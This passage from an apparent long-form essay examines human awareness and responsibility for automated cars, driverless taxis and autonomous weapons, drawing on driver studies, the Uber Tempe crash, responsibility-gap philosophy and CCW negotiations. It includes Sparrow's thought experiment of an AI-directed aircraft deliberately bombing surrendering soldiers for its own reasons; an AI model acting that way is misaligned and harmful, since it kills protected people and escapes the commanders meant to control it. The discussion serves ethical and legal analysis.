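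The numbers are inexact. Each behaviour counts as one, so checking the oil has the same weight as braking in an emergency. Heikoop and colleagues found little research on how automation changes the totals. From level 1 upwards, they relied largely on their own reasoning about what each system does, and they did not test the result on drivers. The increase from 65 to 81 shows only that supervising a car involves additional tasks, not that a level 2 car is a quarter harder to drive.

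### What Tesla drivers say about their attention

Interviews with drivers of level 2 cars give some idea of how they handle this extra work. In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) analysed interviews with users of two Tesla systems. Drivers used Autopilot mainly on motorways, while Full Self-Driving Beta could also make turns and follow a route through a city. The interviewers spoke to 103 people for an average of 78 minutes each, and the analysis covers the 99 interviews that were not in German.

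Tesla had warned Beta users that the system "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and told them to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to act immediately. Of the drivers who discussed their hands, 39 said they kept both on the wheel, 13 said one, and 16 said it depended on the system. Differences between the systems also came up most often when drivers talked about staying alert (26 drivers) and being ready to intervene (28). These figures count only the drivers who raised each theme, so they can't be read as shares of all drivers.

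The drivers were generally more careful with the system they trusted less. One was always ready to take over from Beta but admitted to having "my guards down a little bit more" with Autopilot. Another rested their hands under the wheel on quiet motorways and jiggled it whenever a reminder appeared. A third would look at the scenery or a passenger for longer than someone driving manually could.

Some drivers reported the opposite effect. They said they could look further ahead and check all the mirrors because they no longer had to keep the car in its lane. Automation may well improve situation awareness for drivers who use their spare attention this way. But these are self-reports, and drivers who have stopped noticing things would have trouble reporting it.

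Suryana and colleagues conclude that neither system was fully under meaningful human control. The lane-keeping and blind-spot features usually did what both Tesla and the drivers expected, but emergency braking and collision warnings were less consistent. The car sometimes braked for obstacles that weren't there. The paper cites a 2023 study by Paula and colleagues in which 78 percent of drivers could not override this "phantom braking". Even an alert driver may therefore be unable to correct the car.

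The drivers who discussed responsibility accepted that it was theirs, as the tracing condition requires, but they did not always do what they knew they should. The study may still overstate their understanding, because it treated knowledge as knowing to stay alert and keep both hands on the wheel. Tracing also requires someone to understand what the system can do. A driver who knows Tesla's instructions by heart may still not know that bright sunlight can blind a camera, as one interviewee discovered on the road.

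The sample probably favoured careful and enthusiastic drivers, because the researchers recruited through online Tesla groups and Tesla had selected the Beta users partly by their safety scores. If these drivers relaxed when the car behaved well, less interested ones probably do too. The interviews come from an earlier project that Nordhoff and colleagues published in 2023, so they describe older software. More reliable software would not necessarily help, since the drivers were less attentive with the system they considered more reliable.

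### Taking back the wheel

*Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) summarises earlier experiments on how well people react when something goes wrong, which interviews cannot show. Drivers who only monitor an automated vehicle have too little to do, lose track of the situation, and react more slowly and sometimes incoherently. They do especially badly when they must suddenly take over in an emergency.

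Suryana's 2026 thesis includes a new experiment, run with George and other colleagues, on whether a different way of sharing control would help. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 wore virtual reality headsets and steered a simulated car along a two-way rural road. The car kept to 50 km/h, and they repeatedly had to overtake slower traffic while avoiding oncoming traffic. Each person drove once by hand and eight times with automation. At some point in every automated run, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had not detected the rider.

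Half of the automated runs used what engineers call haptic shared control, in which the driver and the automation could turn the wheel at the same time and the driver could feel the automation's force through it. The other half used traded control, in which a firm enough push on the wheel switched the automation off for a second, after which it gradually took over again if the driver stopped pushing.

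Drivers resisted the swerve much sooner under shared control, by 1.33 standard deviations, and rated their control about one point higher on a ten-point scale. Part of the faster reaction may come from how the researchers measured it, which was the time until the driver's force on the wheel passed a threshold. A driver who is already helping to steer starts closer to that threshold. The time remaining before a collision did not differ reliably between the two modes, so the experiment does not show that shared control was safer.

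Suryana and George had expected drivers who reacted faster to feel more in control. If anything, slower reactions went with higher ratings of control, although this link was weak and failed their stricter statistical test. They had predicted 15 links between drivers' ratings and measured behaviour, and found support for one. The harder the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood what they wanted. Suryana concludes that behaviour alone cannot show whether the tracing condition is met. Drivers' ratings alone also seem insufficient, because a driver who feels in control may not be reacting any better.

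These were good conditions for staying alert, because the participants knew the automation could fail, it failed in every run, and they had no phone to look at. Someone whose car has behaved perfectly for a year has much less reason to expect a swerve. One of the propositions Suryana defended with the thesis is that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously see the situation as potentially hazardous. The Tesla interviews are consistent with this. It puts carmakers in a difficult position, because drivers have less reason to watch as cars become more reliable.

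### Is level 3 a realistic demand?

Calvert and Zgonnikov describe a workshop in which 11 experts from universities, research institutes, industry and government agreed that drivers often lack meaningful control at automation levels 2 and 3. The experts thought drivers trust level 2 systems too much and sometimes do not know which mode the car is in. They called it unrealistic and potentially dangerous to require drivers to intervene at level 3.

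This is informed opinion rather than measurement. The organisers invited people with an interest in automated driving, opened with a talk on why meaningful human control matters, and then asked where it was lacking. They did not ask the experts to rank the problems, and they note that they do not necessarily share the views recorded.

Calvert and Zgonnikov also overstate what level 3 formally requires when they write that the driver must remain vigilant at all times. Under the SAE definition, a level 3 user only has to notice and respond to a request to take over. The user doesn't have to watch for hours, but has only a few seconds to rebuild situation awareness, which the earlier takeover experiments suggest people do badly. This also works only if the car recognises that it needs help.

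For drivers, the experts mainly suggested replacing the single driving test with continuing assessment and training, including simulator practice like that of airline pilots. Practice could preserve the skills that Heikoop and colleagues expect to fade, and would let drivers experience failures safely. It would help less when a driver has the skills but is looking elsewhere.

### The crash in Tempe

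A woman died in such a case in 2018. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

On the evening of 18 March, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system was following a test route in Tempe, Arizona. The system steered, braked, changed lanes and stopped at traffic lights. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene in an emergency, much like a level 2 driver. After about 19 minutes of automated driving, a woman pushing a bicycle began to cross the road ahead, where there was no pedestrian crossing. The street lights were on and the road was dry.

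| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Travelling at about 45 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects the pedestrian | Looking down |
| 5.6 to 1.2 seconds | Classifies her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicts her path correctly | Looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Determines that a collision is imminent, but does not brake for it | Looking down |
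| About 1 second | Still does not brake for her | Looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | Travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

The phone was streaming a television programme, and the operator had been glancing down at it throughout the trip. One glance lasted about five seconds and covered nearly all the time the car was tracking the pedestrian.

The car did not brake 1.2 seconds before impact because Uber had designed it to rely on the operator once hard braking could no longer prevent a collision. The system was not allowed to brake just to make the impact less severe. Uber had also turned off two further safeguards, Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

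The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. An attentive operator, it found, would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact. It ruled out tiredness, intoxication, and any lack of experience or knowledge of the system. The operator therefore understood the system adequately but paid too little attention, a combination that the evaluation cascade could miss.

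The investigators called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and found that Uber had done too little to prevent it. Uber originally put two people in each test car but had since removed the second, which gave the remaining operator more to do and left nobody to notice if she looked away. A camera recorded operators in the driver's seat, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB traced these failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It said that the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed to the crash. Uber later brought back the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time, and kept Volvo's safety systems on.

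Calvert and colleagues analysed this crash and two Tesla crashes, using preliminary information. They find that all three cars failed the tracking condition, since people have an obvious reason to want a car to brake before it hits someone. They also doubt that the drivers met the tracing condition. They argue that knowing how a system works is not enough if a person cannot do what it demands, and that people tend not to realise how slowly they will react after monitoring for a long time.

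The NTSB found that an attentive person could have seen the pedestrian in time to prevent the crash. This finding concerns what the operator should have done that evening. It is compatible with the claim that Uber should have foreseen, when it made one person's attention the last safeguard, that someone left alone with a car that mostly drove itself would at some point stop looking.

### Who watches a driverless taxi?

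Driverless taxis have no operator on board who could lose concentration, but their companies employ remote staff, who may either assist the vehicle or drive it. In remote assistance, a person gives the vehicle information or advice and its software decides how to act on it, so the person needs to understand one question well enough to answer it. In remote driving, the person controls the vehicle's movements directly and needs a continuous and nearly immediate view of the road.

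Most companies say that their staff only assist. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report Senator Edward J. Markey's office published after he questioned seven American companies in early 2026, found one clear exception, Tesla, whose staff can take control of a vehicle and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo, which runs the largest fleet discussed here, denies that its staff drive. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), some of Waymo's American staff could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, but had done so only in training.

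Interiano (2026) describes the usual arrangement in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. When one of Aurora's driverless lorries meets something like an unusual road closure, it sends a request, and a specialist responds with information or advice. The software follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the lorry is meant to make itself safe, for example by pulling off the motorway. May Mobility, whose reply the senator's office published with Interiano's, also lets staff approve choices that the vehicle proposes and that may go beyond its normal permitted behaviour. Sharkey rejected a similar arrangement for weapons.

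### Seventy people and three thousand cars

Waymo (2026) reported that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, though not all of them would have been on the road at once. The fleet drove more than four million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles each hour per assistant on duty. If the vehicles averaged 20 mph, about 17 per assistant would have been moving at any moment.

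Nobody could follow that many cars through traffic, and Waymo does not require its remote staff to. Particle.news' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive* reports that, by Waymo's account, staff give advice only when a car sends a request and do not passively monitor live video. Between requests, an assistant may therefore be unaware of a particular car. When a request arrives, they have to learn where the car is, what is in front of it and what the request is.

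This situation caused panic in Patriot crews, but a car can usually wait. If it has stopped in front of a fallen tree, the assistant can take half a minute to look at the pictures, and the main consequence is a delay. An informed decision with sufficient information is a better standard for this work than full awareness. To reduce distraction and tiredness, Aurora limits personal devices in the workspace and tells staff to leave their desks during breaks, although they work 12-hour shifts.

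A remote assistant always sees the road after a slight delay. The companies that gave figures reported average one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's were 150 milliseconds for its American staff and 250 for those in the Philippines. At 30 mph, a car travels more than three metres in 250 milliseconds. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no established limit for remote assistance. A quarter of a second hardly matters for a stationary car, because the assistant needs much longer to understand the scene, but it matters much more if the car is still moving when it acts on the assistant's answer.

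How often the cars request help would be a better guide to the assistants' awareness than the size of the fleet. If each of Waymo's 3,000 cars sent one request a day, an assistant would receive fewer than two an hour, but if each car sent one an hour, the assistant would have less than a minute and a half for each request. All seven companies refused to tell the senator's office how often their staff intervene. May Mobility said its rate was constantly changing and comparisons between companies could mislead. That may be true, but without such a figure, outsiders cannot tell whether the staff have time to think.

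Remote assistance also depends on the car detecting that it needs help. In Tempe, the system did not detect that it was about to hit someone until 1.2 seconds before impact. A request sent then would have reached an assistant too late, even one with a perfect connection and no other cars to handle. Remote staff can help with problems the car detects, such as a blocked lane. When it misses a problem, safety depends on the people who designed and tested the software. Heikoop and colleagues expected responsibility to shift to these people as automation increased.

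A remote assistant can also get the answer wrong. According to the senator's office, the NTSB found that a Waymo car had relied on incorrect information from an assistant and illegally driven past a school bus with its stop sign extended. The assistant was only advising the car. All seven companies told the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but the car's software did not reject this advice. The senator's office asked whether the assistant held an American driving licence, which Waymo does not require of its overseas staff, and whether a slow connection had delayed the picture, but it established neither.

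## Does an aware human make someone responsible?

When a remote assistant gives a driverless car a wrong answer, there is at least a person to blame, but blaming them may be unfair. They may have had little time, a delayed view of the scene, and no say in how the company organised the work.

Every view of meaningful human control assumes that someone who understands what a system may do can fairly be held responsible for what it does. ICRAC, and Horowitz and Scharre, focus mainly on the people who plan and carry out an attack, while under the Delft tracing condition a designer can also be responsible. The assumption is often true, but a person may know that something is going wrong and have no way to stop it.

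### Matthias on machines that learn

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual shows who is responsible. It describes what the machine will do, so anyone who uses the machine as instructed accepts responsibility for the result. The person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down a house, but the maker is responsible if it explodes.

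A machine that keeps learning while in use disrupts this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that records how hard each kind of ground was to cross, uses these records to choose its route, and drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not steer it there, and the programmer could not have known what it would learn on Mars. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so its designer cannot remove them all beforehand. Knowing that 97 percent of learning lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that any particular lift will avoid errors.

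Matthias doubts that a human supervisor can always fill the responsibility gap, because some machines have information the supervisor lacks and others act too fast to supervise. For example, a program might diagnose lung cancer in a remote area because no specialist is available there. If an expert could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines and must therefore find a new way to deal with the gap.

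The argument does not cover every autonomous weapon. The munition that dives at any radar on its list does not learn, so its commander can predict what it will do, but not who will be near the radar.

### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

Robert Sparrow, one of ICRAC's founders, applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007), which shares its title with Article 36's later paper. He imagines an aircraft, directed by sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The AI had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow finds nobody to charge here:

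- The programmers are not at fault if they warned the buyers of the system's limits. The more it learns and decides for itself, the less they control it, and blaming them becomes like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
- The commander might seem responsible in the way a gunner is for a stray shell. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders only influence what it does.
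- The machine can't be responsible unless someone could punish it, which would require it to suffer. A machine that could suffer in the relevant way would matter morally as a soldier does, so sending it to war would defeat the purpose of sparing soldiers.

Sparrow argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. In his view, killing enemies without such responsibility treats them "like vermin". He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical.

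Sparrow thinks that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but that armed forces would come under pressure to drop the requirement as fighting got faster and enemies attacked the communication links. Even before then, approving an attack may not be enough to make someone responsible for it. If a pilot relies on an AI display that wrongly labels an aircraft as friendly or hostile, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible. The Patriot crews were in much the same position.

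Sparrow accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons that can go astray. His argument has little force against a Harpy, which attacks only the kind of target its makers specified. It has more force against a weapon that works out for itself how to carry out an order.

### Four gaps instead of one

Matthias and Sparrow focus mainly on blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that responsibility takes several forms and that AI can create a gap in each. The last column shows what their definitions suggest an operator's awareness would achieve, though they do not address that question separately.

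| Gap | What is missing | What an operator's awareness could do |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone it is fair to blame for a wrong, given what they intended, knew or controlled | Close the gap, if the operator could also have acted |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to each other | Close it for the operator's own decision, but not for what opaque software did |
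| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their conduct to a public body that may question and judge them | Very little, because many of the choices lie with software experts and contractors |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil it | Close part of it, since knowing a duty does not supply the ability or the motivation |

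An officer may approve a strike that software has recommended. If she examined the evidence and had time to refuse, she can explain her decision and fairly take the blame if it was wrong. But she probably can't explain why the software picked that building, or why the ministry bought the software. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite private contractors in the United States that were unable or unwilling to explain failures in the systems they supplied for allocating welfare benefits. A clerk who paid closer attention still could not have explained those failures.

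Active responsibility concerns harm that people should prevent, while the other three forms concern what has already happened. Soldiers may know that they must use a weapon lawfully and still use it unlawfully because they were poorly trained or could not resist pressure from superiors. A requirement for awareness would not prevent this harm, because these soldiers would already meet it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that explainable software would not solve the problem. Experts may be able to explain a complex system only after an accident, when it is too late to prevent it. An explanation is also not always necessary to hold someone responsible. A trained commander who knows that a weapon is unpredictable and deploys it anyway can fairly be blamed if it unlawfully kills civilians.

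Knowing that one cannot predict a machine is a reason not to use it where an error could kill, and this is a good answer to much of what Matthias says. But it blames the person who decided to deploy the system. To be responsible, an operator who had no part in that decision needs instead to know what the system is doing at the time and to have a chance to act on it.

### Is there really a gap?

Sparrow compares his weapons to child soldiers, who can make their own decisions but are too young to be fully responsible. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think this comparison defeats his argument. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and Kony and his adult lieutenants are undoubtedly responsible for the killings that followed. Similarly, someone who lets a learner drive a car alone is negligent. If a weapon is nearly but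 not fully competent, the senior officers and politicians who deploy it are responsible for its unjust killings.

Simpson and Müller do accept a narrower responsibility gap, and they use a bridge as an example. Public authorities decide how reliable the bridge has to be. If it has a five-ton limit and collapses under a seven-ton lorry, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the concrete contained too much sand, the engineer is responsible. But if a once-in-300-years flood destroys a properly built bridge, perhaps nobody is to blame, because building it to withstand such a flood would have wasted money.

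They would treat autonomous weapons the same way. Regulators would set the required reliability, engineers would meet it, and commanders would use the weapon only in the conditions it was designed for. In principle, the standard might allow a weapon to attack one noncombatant for every 100 combatants. If everyone had done their job, nobody would deserve blame for those deaths.

This sounds callous, so Simpson and Müller add conditions based on fairness as well as on the number of deaths. In an example they develop from the philosopher James Lenman, each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy would cut the expected deaths to 11, but only by making the risk five times higher for a million people, who could reasonably object. Another would remove the risk for half the population and halve it for everyone else, so about ten people would die and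 nobody's risk would rise. Simpson and Müller think an autonomous weapon could be fair in this way if it spared one side's soldiers, put the other side's civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and kept the risk to those civilians as low as technology allows.

On this account, the operator needs to know little more than the conditions in which the weapon is safe to use. The engineers and regulators need to know how often it makes mistakes. This is hard to establish in war, because they would have to compare the number of civilians the weapon kills with the number a human force would have killed in the same battles.

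Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable. But they reply that Simpson and Müller assume someone can set reasonable standards for AI, as engineers do for bridges, when that is the point in dispute. They also worry about leaving the standard to technical experts, who might honestly conclude that nobody was at fault when an informed public would disagree. Partly for this reason, courts have become less willing to rely on doctors' opinions alone in medical negligence cases.

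In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argues that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machine. People will probably go on holding somebody responsible, as he expects, but they could hold the wrong person responsible.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a complex system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

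One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing into the reactor, but it was losing water. The control room had no direct indicator of an important water level, and the instrument the operators used instead gave a misleading reading. Managers had also left a recurring blockage unrepaired for weeks. Yet early news reports mainly blamed human error.

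In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The crew misunderstood the situation, and all 228 people on board died. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors on that model. Under American rules, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does. A certified autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the pilot then fails, only the pilot appears to be at fault.

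Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents while its display indicated that it had not delivered the dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public only after months of investigation, and that the technicians could not have known about the fault unless patients reported pain. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the operators knew that something was wrong but did not have enough information or authority to fix it.

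An operator who had some warning may be easier to blame than one who knew nothing. Efforts to make operators more aware, such as adding an alarm or camera, can therefore increase the blame they face without giving them more control. Elish studied a few famous accidents and American perceptions of them, so her cases can't show how often this happens. She accepts that the operators in both accidents made serious mistakes.

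The effect of a rule about operator awareness depends on whom it binds. A rule against deploying a system unless its operator can realistically stay aware protects the public and puts the burden on designers, managers and commanders. If the rule only orders the operator to pay attention, a company can build a system that nobody could supervise and then blame the operator. ICRAC's conditions protect the public, because they count against using any weapon that does not allow its operator to meet them. An instruction to keep both hands on the wheel is an order to the driver, and such an order is fair only if ordinary trained people could usually obey it with the same display, warning time and hours of boredom. Hawley's evidence suggests that many Patriot crews could not have obeyed an order to stay attentive.

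### Who paid for the crashes in Tempe and Key Largo?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that legal requirements differ for different kinds of responsibility. Some civil liability requires only a fairly simple causal link to the harm. Criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so convicting someone who lacked these may be unfair and difficult in practice.

Elish used the fatal Uber crash in Tempe as an example of a possible moral crumple zone. When she wrote, it was unclear whether the operator had been looking at her phone or at the car's screen. The NTSB later found that the operator's phone had distracted her, which makes her partly to blame, but the NTSB also faulted Uber.

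Only the operator faced criminal charges. Prosecutors decided in March 2019 not to prosecute Uber, and later charged her with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with the victim's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed sum.

*Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024), a chapter on criminal law, treats this outcome as typical of a tendency to consider users' responsibility before developers'. Programmers are harder to convict because the prosecution must connect work done at a desk to a death that may come years later. The chapter suggests asking whether the programmer could have foreseen the risk and whether preventing it was part of their job. This test can leave gaps in liability. A confusing dashboard might excuse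 a driver who failed to react, but designing dashboards is arguably not the programmer's job, so prosecutors would have to look for someone else in the company.

A civil jury can divide the fault between a driver and a manufacturer. In April 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle, killing a young woman and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it, with his foot on the accelerator. On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It set compensation at about $129 million and ordered Tesla to pay its share, about $43 million, plus another $200 million as punishment. Tesla blamed the driver alone and said it would appeal.

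The jury put most of the fault on the driver, who knew he was supposed to watch the road but told the court that he had trusted the technology too much. It also held the company partly responsible, although the fault would have been entirely the driver's if awareness alone decided responsibility. This division seems to fit what happened better than the result in Tempe, though other courts may divide fault differently.

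### What a war crime requires

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) examines whether the programmer, the manufacturer, the commander or the robot would be held legally responsible if an autonomous weapon broke the law. Responsibility for war crimes depends heavily on what the accused knew.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, normally requires both intent and knowledge. A person must mean to do the act, and must either mean to cause the result or be aware that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. The crime of attacking civilians requires intentionally directing the attack at them. The crime of launching a disproportionate attack requires knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage.

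An honest mistake usually rules out intent. An officer who approves a strike on a school, honestly believing it is a barracks, has not intentionally attacked civilians. Under the statute, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the person lacked the required intent or knowledge, and the statute does not expressly require the mistake to be reasonable. A careless officer may therefore escape conviction, although a court may well doubt that someone who ignored obvious signs was honestly mistaken.

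The harder case is a commander who sends the radar-seeking munition over a town for twelve hours, knowing that the enemy may park its radar beside a hospital. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would probably hold the commander culpable for any resulting deaths. But on the usual reading of the Rome Statute, knowing that something might happen is not enough for guilt. For attacks on civilians, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, so the commander might be guilty under its standard but not under the Rome Statute.

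Command responsibility requires less knowledge. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders can be guilty if they knew, or should have known, that forces under their effective control were committing crimes or about to do so, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. But the rule covers crimes by subordinates, and as *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* points out, an AI system can't have the guilty mind that a crime requires. A commander may therefore be liable if a soldier uses an autonomous weapon to murder civilians, but not under this rule if the weapon kills them and no human has committed a crime.

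The law of war crimes can therefore reward ignorance, because the less a commander finds out before launching, the harder it is to prove knowledge. A duty to be informed would help even if it led to few war crimes convictions, because an armed force could discipline a commander who launched without the necessary information. States that are party to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions are also responsible for all acts of their armed forces and may owe compensation for violations, even if no court convicts anyone.

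## What governments and regulators have agreed that humans must know

Under the law of war crimes, a commander's guilt depends mostly on what they knew, so other rules are needed to require commanders to find out more before they attack. The Pentagon has had such a policy since 2012, and the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) spent 2024 to 2026 trying to agree on an international text. Road regulators have written much more exact rules, but these increasingly specify when a driver may stop paying attention.

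### Judgment in the American directive

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy that Scharre's team drafted in 2012, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon kept that phrase when it reissued the directive on 25 January 2023. OpenAI's terms for its work with the Pentagon, published in early 2026, still cited the 2023 version.

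The United States explained why it prefers "judgment" to "control" in a 2018 working paper for the CCW. An operator who reflexively approves every strike a machine recommends may have full control of the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment. People can also exercise judgment by giving up control, for example by fitting fighter jets with a system that takes over from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground. Someone who can direct the machine has control, but exercising judgment requires thinking about the use of force. They can do that thinking before launch, as in Horowitz's examples.

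The working paper calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. This flexibility is reasonable, but it makes the standard hard to enforce. American rules had the same problem when they required "positive human control" of Patriot without defining the term.

The directive is firmer about what people must know of the weapon itself. Commanders and operators need training to understand what its autonomous functions can and cannot do in realistic conditions. Its displays and controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or get further input from the operator.

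The directive adds little about the target and its surroundings, beyond requiring people to use the weapon with appropriate care and to follow the law of war and their rules of engagement. If a commander sends the radar-seeking munition over a town for twelve hours, and intended both the place and the duration, the munition stays within the directive's limits on time and area. Only the law of war then requires anyone to consider who may be near the radar during those hours.

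Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them, although the deputy secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent. Supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massive attacks don't need the review. According to Hawley's evidence, the crews of these systems find it hardest to stay aware. The directive doesn't ban any type of weapon, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without any other state's agreement.

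### What the CCW experts kept and what they cut

In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked a Group of Governmental Experts, made up of their own delegates, to agree on elements of an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft after each round of talks.

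The December 2025 version of the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) used the standard "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This combined "judgement", the American term, with "control", the campaigners' term, but left out "meaningful". One side event that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists for the group's last session mentions "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

The draft of July 2026 still required a good deal of knowledge. According to ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it prohibited using an autonomous weapon if people could not anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. It also required human judgement and control, with four practical measures for achieving them. The weapon's operation had to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. To comply, somebody would have had to understand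 the weapon well enough to foresee what it would do in a particular place. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered in March, had welcomed measures to give users a "functional understanding" of these systems and called such understanding a key component of meaningful human control.

On 3 September, the day before the session ended, the chair softened one of these requirements. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2026), he told delegates that "an understanding is difficult to ensure", so the new wording would ensure only that "it can be understood". The Delft researchers disagreed over much the same question of whether someone must actually understand a system or only be in a position to understand it.

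The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply. But it no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethics, or design and development, and it now covers only the law of war instead of all international law. Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions.

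The group therefore kept the demand on the person but removed many of the requirements on the machine that would have made it possible to meet. Elish warns about this kind of arrangement, in which an operator can take the blame for a system they had no way of understanding. The cuts may matter less in practice, because the law of war already forbids attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit. A commander who has no idea what a weapon will do still can't lawfully launch it at a town. But the July draft would have given designers clearer instructions.

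### A particular formation or a type of target

The adopted report also defines these weapons, partly by what people know about the target. The definition covers any combination of weapons and other technology that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and killing someone without intervention by a human operator. Before the group adopted it, the chair said in another session transcribed by the United Nations that he understood a "specific group of targets" to mean a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. On his reading, the weapon is still autonomous if they choose only a category and leave the system to pick objects within it. Amoroso and Tamburrini make a similar distinction.

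It is harder to say which machine the operator has to understand. Aurel Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the group dropped an earlier requirement that the components be functionally integrated, so they now only have to operate together. In a network of sensors, software and launchers, one sensor may find the target, another confirm it and a third machine fire, and these roles can change during a battle. Sari thinks states may have to legally review equipment that is not itself a weapon. Even an operator trained on every part of the network might not know in advance which parts a given attack would rely on.

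Türkiye also stated for the record that it reads the text's references to control and human judgment as creating no new legal standard and not requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. In its view, a weapon may perform autonomous functions within limits that a human authorised earlier. Roorda would probably agree, but ICRAC would not. Although Türkiye's statement does not bind other states, the group adopted the report knowing that Türkiye had joined on this understanding. The consensus is therefore not evidence that states agreed on anything stricter.

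### The November Review Conference

The experts' report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which began in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed negotiating a draft protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of talks each year. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries had just voted in a UN General Assembly committee for the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Nine abstained, and only the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. But the CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

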